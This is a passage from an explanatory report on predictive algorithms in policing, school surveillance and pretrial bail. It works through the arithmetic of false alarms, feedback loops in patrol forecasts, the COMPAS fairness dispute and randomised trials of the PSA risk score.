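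Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a rule commits schools to a severe response before anyone has assessed how likely the threat is.

Interventions meant to help can also do harm. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

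### Screening in stages

Defenders of screening reply that nobody has to detain or even telephone the 10,089 flagged people, because the first flag can simply lead to a second check. In the invented city, the base rate among flagged people is 0.9%, about 90 times higher than in the whole population, so the second check produces far fewer false alarms for each true case it catches. The table assumes that each new check also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, and that its errors are independent of those of earlier checks.

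| After | Violent people still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Third check | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Two more checks turn a nearly worthless flag into one that is nearly certain to be correct. But the three checks together miss 27 of the 100 violent people, compared with 10 after the first check, because a later check can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped.

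This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. Suppose that 10% of the harmless people flagged at the first check are certain to be flagged at the second, perhaps because both checks rely on the same message or arrest record. The second check then flags about 1,090 harmless people instead of 100, and precision falls from 45% to 7%. If both checks always made the same mistakes about harmless people, the second would remove no false alarms.

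So a second stage needs new information, which it often has in air passenger screening. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with a wanted person, and staff can settle that by comparing other details. They can't check in the same way whether a passenger will commit a crime next year, and a reviewer who studies his booking for longer may only become more confident in the software's guess.

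Gaggle also uses human reviewers. The company says trained staff check for false positives before they alert a school, according to the AI Incident Database, although the students suing the Lawrence district allege that outside contractors do this work. The alerts that Lawrence officials dismissed had already been through this review. A reviewer in another state who sees a worrying sentence has little more information than the software had, while a teacher may remember assigning the essay it came from. The most useful check was probably the last one, by people who knew the pupils, but in the Tennessee case an arrest came before their knowledge could help much.

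### Why misses are harder to count

False alarms are easier to count than misses because someone reviews each alert and can record that it was wrong, for example when it turns out to be about a homework assignment. A miss leaves no record until the harm happens, and then only if someone reports the harm and connects it with the system's failure to raise an alert. In the invented city, investigators could count the false alarms by following up the 10,089 flagged people. They would have to find the ten misses among the 989,911 people whom the system did not flag, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would most likely contain none.

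The Bernalillo researchers could count misses because the courts had records of everyone in the study, flagged or not, but their count of 743 is probably too low. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that arrest data leave out every crime that led to no arrest. The data may also include wrongful arrests, which make some false alarms look like correct predictions.

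Detention also hides false alarms, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have caused harm if released. Severson and Ferguson therefore had to exclude 9,901 closed cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community. Offering help causes a milder form of this problem. If a pupil sees a counsellor and then hurts nobody, the counselling may have prevented harm, or the prediction may have been a false alarm.

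Outsiders often can't see even the errors that are easy to count. Lurye found that companies closely guard their false alarm rates, so the Lawrence figures came out only through a public records request. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees in their lawsuit because it broke the state's open records law.

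Misses that become known get far more attention than false alarms. A false alarm usually affects one family, who may prefer to keep it quiet, whereas an attack that nobody stopped is national news. The Commission traces the growth of passenger data rules to the attacks of 2001 in the United States, 2004 in Madrid and 2005 in London. False alarms can create pressure to flag less, but usually on a smaller scale. For example, after Gaggle wrongly flagged a Lawrence photography class for nudity, the district adjusted the software's settings.

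Tightening a system after a miss is sometimes right, because the miss may reveal a fault. But a system with 90% sensitivity will miss ten of the 100 violent people in the invented city even when it works as designed. Suppose officials respond to one of those misses by lowering the cut-off, which raises sensitivity to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The system now catches five more violent people and flags 19,998 more harmless ones, or about 4,000 for each extra violent person caught. Acting on the original flags was worthwhile if stopping a violent person did at least 111 times as much good as a false alarm did harm, but acting on the extra flags is worthwhile only if it does about 4,000 times as much.

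## How do predictions distort the data they learn from?

The error rates in the previous section depend on a count of what happened after each prediction, and in policing the prediction affects that count. Police send officers to look for crime where it is predicted, and the extra searching can make a wrong prediction look right. Predictions also prompt interventions that may stop the predicted crime, which can make a correct prediction look wrong.

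### What gets into police records

A crime enters police records if someone reports it or an officer finds it. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics runs a household survey that also covers unreported crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses this survey to estimate that police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. The share was 75% for car theft, 41% for burglary and 25% for most other theft, so a map of reported crime is much more complete for stolen cars than for stolen bicycles.

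Speeding and drug possession have no victim to call the police, so the records depend on how hard officers look and whom they stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) measured this effect for speeding, using data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24–33% more likely to get a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. A model trained on those citations would overestimate how much minority drivers speed, even if it had no flaws of its own.

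Better policing can also raise recorded crime. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that people may report more crimes once they start working with the police. A programme that wins residents' trust could then appear to have increased crime.

### The urn model

In a feedback loop, predictions guide where people look, and what they find becomes the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of red balls is the current estimate of A's share of crime.

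1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, one more ball of the same colour goes in too.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first find happens to be in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and A gets two-thirds of patrols until the next find. After 98 finds, A's share of the 100 balls is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a level that can be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Each new ball changes the mix less than the one before, so nothing corrects the luck of the early draws.

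The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The more balls the urn starts with, the less that share varies by chance and the closer it tends to stay to the starting share. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more, A's long-run share will average 60%, even though the districts are identical. In this case, the loop preserves the old imbalance on average.

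The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If x is A's share of patrols, A's expected share of new balls is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

When x is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is A's true share of crime. But the officer then patrols A a little less, which lowers A's share of the next finds. The formula gives a value below x for every x between 0% and 100%, so A's share keeps shrinking and B eventually gets all the patrols, however small the gap in crime.

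But "eventually" can mean a very long time. If we ignore luck, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Starting from one ball each, A would still get 22% of patrols when the urn held a million black balls, which would take more than 30,000 years at one patrol a day. A larger gap or discarding old data, as real systems do, speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, to simulate a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier area had 56.7% of the crime, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up receiving all the patrols.

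Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two Oakland areas, with different weights for reported crimes and for crimes that officers find.

| Weight of reported crimes | Busier area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
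| 100% | 57% |

Even a few reports prevent a complete takeover, and with equal weights the error is only about three percentage points. The loop should therefore be weak for burglary and car theft, which police mostly learn about from victims. Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic because, in their simulations, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when it received many reports. Their model also makes the generous assumption that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

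One correction is to give less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds crime on 10% of days in each. The officer records nine crimes in A and one in B, although crime is equally common in both. The correction keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, so on average it keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, or 0.9 from each. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people from groups they have oversampled.

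A police department could apply this correction without access to the vendor's code, because it only filters the data that go in. In simulated one-year runs with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts stayed around the true share of crime, though they were still noisy. But the correction can't help a district that gets no patrols, because officers find no crime there to count. It also depends on officers being equally good at finding crime in both places, which the Florida speeding data give some reason to doubt.

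### Oakland and Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for the loop is a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* They estimated drug use in Oakland by applying data from a national health survey to a synthetic population resembling the city's, then compared the estimates with police records of drug crime. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

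Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity came from the records alone, before any feedback. To simulate feedback, they added 20% more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for targeted and untargeted map squares then grew steadily.

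PredPol reasonably replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the study used drug crimes because health surveys offer an independent measure of drug use, and that any police data will reflect uneven policing or reporting. That is true, but the size of the bias also matters, and we can infer little about the gap in burglary reports from a 200-fold gap in drug arrests.

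*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), by PredPol's founders and a colleague, used arrest data from the randomised Los Angeles trial. It compared days when police used the software's predictions with days when they used an analyst's. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

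Inside the squares, however, arrests roughly doubled on software days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime in the squares the software chose. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on software days in the third (8.5%, against 14.9%). Adjusting for crime is sensible, but it works only if the patrols didn't raise the number of recorded crimes.

The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst to the software did not change which ethnic groups police arrested. It can't show that either map was fair, because both could have led to equally biased arrests, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial wasn't suited to detecting a feedback loop either. The maps alternated at random, so crimes recorded on analyst days also went into the software's data, and any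 slow drift would have been hard to see.

The two studies mostly agree, although they are often cited against each other. The Los Angeles software used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Police can choose whether to pursue some other crimes, such as drug possession, and Brantingham and colleagues wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts used arrests or crimes of that kind.

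### Does the loop always amplify?

The urn model and the Oakland simulation both assume that patrols find crime but never prevent it. If patrols do prevent crime, the feedback can reverse, so that a patrolled square records fewer burglaries, its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) found signs of both effects in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts. The software kept calculating squares from the old list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they were not told about.

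Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or nearly 30%, though the margin of error runs from almost no effect to about twice that estimate. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 squares, a large increase compared with the average of 0.5. Jabri suggests that people may be more likely to report shots when police are nearby, and that officers may hear shots themselves. The forecasts used both types of incident, so patrols would have lowered later forecasts by reducing serious crime and raised them by increasing gunshot calls.

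Jabri also found that patrols led to disproportionately more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result, because Jabri compared directed patrols with no directed patrols, while the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of directing them. Patrols directed by a human analyst's map might have had the same effect on traffic arrests.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) directly compares predictive policing with ordinary crime maps. The study used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol's algorithm and under two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month and one on at least a year. Its eight settings varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

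PredPol had the best average accuracy in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. Hot-spot maps therefore have feedback loops too. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings, so a short trial could make PredPol look better than it would after several years.

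The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods for patrols, but with records of all crimes it shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Semsar and colleagues assumed that residents everywhere reported the same share of crime and that patrols deterred no crime, so their simulation could not produce the self-correcting loop that Jabri's results suggest. They also describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims rarely called the police got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate, and this kind of neglect can occur without any feedback.

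Researchers also disagree about whether feedback loops require biased data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues report that current algorithms create these loops even when crime is completely random, much as the urn does with equal rates. Semsar and colleagues object that this simulation sent police to only ten areas, so clusters would have appeared anyway. Both could be right, since real police departments also don't have enough officers to patrol everywhere.

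### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Missing outcomes are results that nobody can ever observe because a decision, such as detention, prevented them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) expresses the problem in one line:

Y = D × Y*

- Y* is 1 if the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and 0 if not.
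- Y is what the records show.

If a defendant is detained (D = 0), the records show no misconduct (Y = 0), whatever he would have done if released (Y*). A zero in the records can therefore mean either that the defendant was released and behaved well, or that he was detained and nobody knows how he would have behaved.

A tool that predicts whether defendants will miss court can misjudge their risk whether its training data leaves out detained people or counts them as failures. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, but half have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back. If released, 10% of that half would miss court, compared with 40% of the others. A judge notices the relatives and releases only the defendants who have one there. A tool trained only on the people released would give all 100 a 10% risk, when the true average is 25%. If its designers counted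 everyone in jail as a failure, the tool would give them all a 55% risk. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns of the second kind of error, where inflated risk estimates go along with judges being more willing to accept detention.

One partial remedy relies on differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes supply some of the missing data. But there are still no outcomes for people whom no judge releases, and these can be the gravest cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

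Milder interventions still let police observe the outcome, but may change it. Suppose police visit all 200 people on a list and 20 of them go on to commit a violent crime. The list appears to have a precision of only 10%. But the police records would be identical whether 100 people would have committed a crime and the visits stopped 80 of them, or only 20 ever would have and the visits had no effect. If the software then learns from those records, it will treat all 200 people as low-risk, and police may stop visiting people the programme was helping.

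In medicine, the same problem can make predictions look better than they are. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient never to recover, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which studies forecasts after cardiac arrest, uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose outcome is unknown. This is better than ignoring those patients, but it means checking the forecast against experts' guesses instead of observed outcomes.

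### Withholding the intervention

The reliable way to tell good prevention from false alarms is to withhold the intervention from some of the flagged people, chosen at random. For example, police might visit only a random half of the 200 people on the list.

| | Crimes among 100 visited | Crimes among 100 not visited |
|---|---|---|
| Good list, effective visits | 10 | 50 |
| Poor list, useless visits | 10 | 10 |

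The unvisited group shows how accurate the predictions were, and the difference between the groups shows the effect of the visits. Without random selection, police would probably visit the people who worried them most, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Jabri's unsent squares were an accidental version of this design.

Even a perfect trial gives only averages. It can show that visits prevented about 40 crimes per 100 people, but not which people would have committed them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about bail. Without extra assumptions, nobody can establish what a particular detained person would have done if released. One such assumption, that the intervention never makes anyone more dangerous, is not safe to make about jail.

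Researchers can randomise the information instead of withholding the intervention. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) draws on a trial that randomised whether the judge in each case received the defendant's Public Safety Assessment score. The judge still decided whether to release the defendant. This design is easier to defend, and it can show whether giving judges the score changes later outcomes, but it can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

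Withholding patrols from a few squares risks some extra burglaries, which most people would accept in order to find out whether the patrols work. Leaving alone someone who may be about to kill is much harder to justify. In the previous section's invented city, the system flagged 10,089 people, of whom 90 were going to commit serious violence. If police visited a random half of those flagged and each visit halved the risk, we would expect about 45 people in the unvisited group to commit serious violence, and 22 or 23 in the visited group. The trial would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but it would allow about 22 violent crimes that visits could have prevented.

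There are still good arguments for trials that randomly select which flagged people police visit. Police rarely have enough officers to visit everyone on a list of 10,000. If they can reach only half, a lottery needn't reduce the number of visits, though it prevents police from starting with the highest scores. The visits may also be useless or harmful, in which case the unvisited group loses nothing. Medical researchers withhold promising treatments for the same reason. A trial can also compare two interventions, such as a police visit and a call from a counsellor, so that nobody flagged goes without help.

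None of this works for harms that are both grave and very rare. Suppose a system aims to prevent attacks that would otherwise happen about once a decade. Even if someone were willing to leave a random half of the flagged people alone, that group would commit too few attacks to test the predictions. Investigators can sometimes confirm a threat directly by finding weapons or a written plan, but many people who make plans never carry them out. A decade without an attack would also be weak evidence that the system works. If such attacks happen independently of one another, there is a 37% chance of ten years without one even if the system does nothing.

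## Have pretrial risk scores made decisions better or fairer?

Judges still decide whom to hold before trial in courts that use risk scores. A score can therefore help only if it provides information the judge would have missed, the judge acts on it, and that action changes what the defendant does. Risk scores have some predictive power, but in the two randomised trials described below, showing judges a score moved only about 6% of bail decisions towards its advice, with no detectable change in new arrests.

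### What goes into a score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, turns nine facts about a defendant into three results. R Street Institute (2023) lists the facts:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- past misdemeanour convictions
- past felony convictions
- past violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
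- older missed court dates
- any past sentence to incarceration

Race and sex are not on the list. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the developers apparently estimated the weights with an ordinary regression and rounded them to whole numbers. The results are two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and the violence flag discussed earlier. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to report the three results separately, show the judge all nine answers, and never calculate the scores by hand.

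Courts usually add a recommendation about release, bail and supervision. Local rules convert the scores into this recommendation, and they reflect the county's resources and tolerance for risk, so two defendants with identical scores can get different advice in different counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in Utah receive a file with the scores, the nine answers, the past events behind those answers and the recommendation.

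COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), covers much more of a person's life, including family, work, education, drug use and living situation as well as criminal history. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores, and Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged that secrecy in court. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a simple weighted sum, so COMPAS is probably simpler than its length suggests.

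Neither tool predicts very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including these two, that reported AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who goes on to reoffend than to one who doesn't. These tools do so about two times in three, while a coin toss would do so half the time.

### The COMPAS dispute

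*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Overall, the tool looked even-handed, since its predictions that someone would reoffend were right for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Its predictions of violent crime were right only 20% of the time, which is unsurprising because violent crime is rarer.

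However, COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants more often than that of white defendants. Mathbabe's blog post *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016) quotes ProPublica's finding that, among people with no recorded reoffending over the two years, COMPAS had put 45% of Black defendants in the higher-risk categories, compared with 23% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that its scores were unbiased because they were about equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica answered that the tool looked that way to its customers, mainly judges, but very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. Both sets of calculations were roughly correct, but Northpointe was comparing precision while ProPublica was comparing false positive rates.

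*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data set, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error hardly affects the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But by a rough calculation, correcting it lowers the tool's precision from about 60% to about 51%, so nearly half the people COMPAS flagged had no recorded reoffending.

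### Why both standards cannot hold

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, and a separate team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg soon proved that the two sides were asking for incompatible things. Chouldechova's version follows from the precision formula given earlier. With base rate b, sensitivity s, precision p and false positive rate f, rearranging it gives

f = s × b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p

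If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 100 of 750, or 13% |

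A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get one as a harmless person in group B. This gap can arise even if the tool doesn't use group membership as an input. Kleinberg's team proved that tools that give percentages instead of flags have a similar problem, unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

A designer can choose which inequality to accept. Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Its precision is then 75% in group A and 50% in group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on flagged people in group B. The designer could instead equalise precision at 60% and the false positive rate at 13%, but the tool would then catch only 20% of reoffenders in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

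The proofs don't settle who was right about Broward County. Recorded reoffending was more common there among Black defendants, so a score with equal precision and sensitivity across groups would still have produced some gap in false positive rates. But that explanation doesn't help a harmless person in jail, and the gap matters more if a flag leads to jail than if it leads to a text message about the next court date. Better prediction would shrink the gap. If precision and sensitivity were both 90%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 3%.

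The same arithmetic applies to a judge without software, who also jails some people who would have done no harm. A gap between groups in the tool's false positive rates is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer the judge. The tool's gap should be compared with the judge's, which is much harder to measure.

Studies of other tools have been fairly reassuring on precision. Of the 11 studies in the review of pretrial tools, three found that the tools predicted less accurately for defendants of colour, and the other eight found broadly comparable results. *Public safety assessment* (2020), which examined 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the link between the PSA's missed-court score and actual missed dates differed by race, but concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that most such studies use Northpointe's standard. The studies might have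 reached different conclusions with ProPublica's.

### Arrests and offences

The COMPAS dispute depends on base rates, which come from police and court records. Those records partly reflect where officers look for crime, so arrests are a disputed measure of offending.

Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so 20% of defendants are rearrested in the first and 10% in the second. A tool calibrated on those arrests would rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. It would also pass a later accuracy check, because the check would use the same kind of arrest data. Scores can therefore be equally precise for arrests in both neighbourhoods without being equally precise for crimes.

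How much policing distorts a risk score probably depends on the crime being predicted. Police have less discretion over shootings than over drug possession, so a score for serious violence should be less distorted than one for any new arrest. Differences in recorded base rates may reflect both real differences in offending and differences in policing, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two for a whole court system. Judges who work without a score read the same criminal records, so abandoning the tool wouldn't remove the problem.

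Missed court dates are a better measure, since the court sees who turns up. But the record still depends on the court's decisions. In Utah's trial, a missed date counted only if the court issued a warrant for it.

### The case for scores

Unaided judges do not set a high standard for risk scores to meet. In a 1975 study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. Fatigue and a defendant's demeanour can also sway a judge, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

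In 2018, Kleinberg and another group of colleagues made the best-known case for using algorithms in bail decisions. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and compared its choices with those of judges. In their simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do either while reducing racial disparities.

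To deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges, the partial remedy described earlier. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge, with a similar 100, releases 80.
2. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and "jails" them.
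3. The researchers count crimes among the other 80. All of them really went free, so their outcomes are on record.
4. If those 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom else to jail.

For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to simulate outcomes under several assumptions about how much these defendants differed from others with similar records. They also chose a court where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, because elsewhere a judge might jail a low-risk defendant for another legitimate reason.

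The study also found that judges paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

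These are strong reasons to think better decisions are possible. But the large gains come from letting an algorithm decide, whereas real courts use scores as advice. "Crime" in the study also meant mainly failing to appear in court. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist who reanalysed the data under weaker assumptions, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether to replace all of their decisions depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

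### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk tool mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points over the following months, according to The Intercept (2020), drawing on a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

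The tool did influence judges, apparently not only through the information it gave them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. A judge who followed a recommendation to release someone can point to it if that person then commits a crime.

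Albright found that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This could happen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, for example if the judges who followed lenient recommendations saw mostly white defendants.

Virginia used its tool for sentencing, not bail, and hoped to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores initially led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges used the scores less over time, and the expected gain in public safety did not occur, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* summarizes the two researchers' work and concludes that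 the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration.

Many of the overrides in Virginia involved young defendants whom the tool rated high-risk but judges treated leniently. These overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame, and a judge may think a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old but less to blame. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment, slightly increased reoffending, and lengthened young people's sentences relative to everyone else's.

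Other overrides are harder to defend because they gave Black defendants longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. Even perfectly fair scores would not have prevented this, because the unfairness came from judges' decisions about when to ignore them.

### The trials in Dane County and Utah

Kentucky's judges might have changed their habits in 2011 for reasons unrelated to the tool. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this problem. Court commissioners there, who handle first hearings, decide whether a defendant must pay cash bail or can leave on a signed promise to return. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

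If scores matter anywhere, it should be in close cases like one described by Associated Press (2019). The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an alleged attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, said it was "a close call" and released him without cash bail, in line with the PSA.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% avoided cash bail when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest or similar before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. There was no significant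 difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

In a newer trial in four Utah counties, by contrast, judges decide from a paper file, without a hearing, and their decisions are much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. The table's disagreement figures for Dane County come from interim data on 1,891 first arrests, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The Utah figures are calculated from percentages that Imai and colleagues give for 9,855 cases.

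| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA's advice compared with judges | Harsher | More lenient |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, score hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, score shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| New arrests, score hidden | 27% | 16% |
| New arrests, score shown | 28% | 17% |

The rates of new arrest in Utah and Dane County aren't comparable, because Utah's cover two years and Dane County's cover the time before the case ended. But the shift in decisions was almost the same size in both places, at about six percentage points. Decisions became harsher for high-scoring defendants in Dane County and more lenient overall in Utah, where the share of defendants who did not have to post cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. A county that adopts the PSA to reduce bail should therefore first check whether its judges are harsher than the PSA's recommendations.

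Utah's result is more encouraging because fewer people had to pay bail, and the small difference in new arrests could easily be due to chance. However, defendants who don't have to pay bail may still be held on other charges or for immigration authorities, so jail time may have fallen by less than the use of cash bail. Imai and colleagues also show that the more harmful one considers unnecessary cash bail, the better decisions made with the PSA look.

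Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect in Dane County. The PSA may have predicted poorly there, since defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that requiring a small cash bail, instead of releasing defendants on a promise, would keep only about 5% of them from misbehaving and would not change what the other 95% do.

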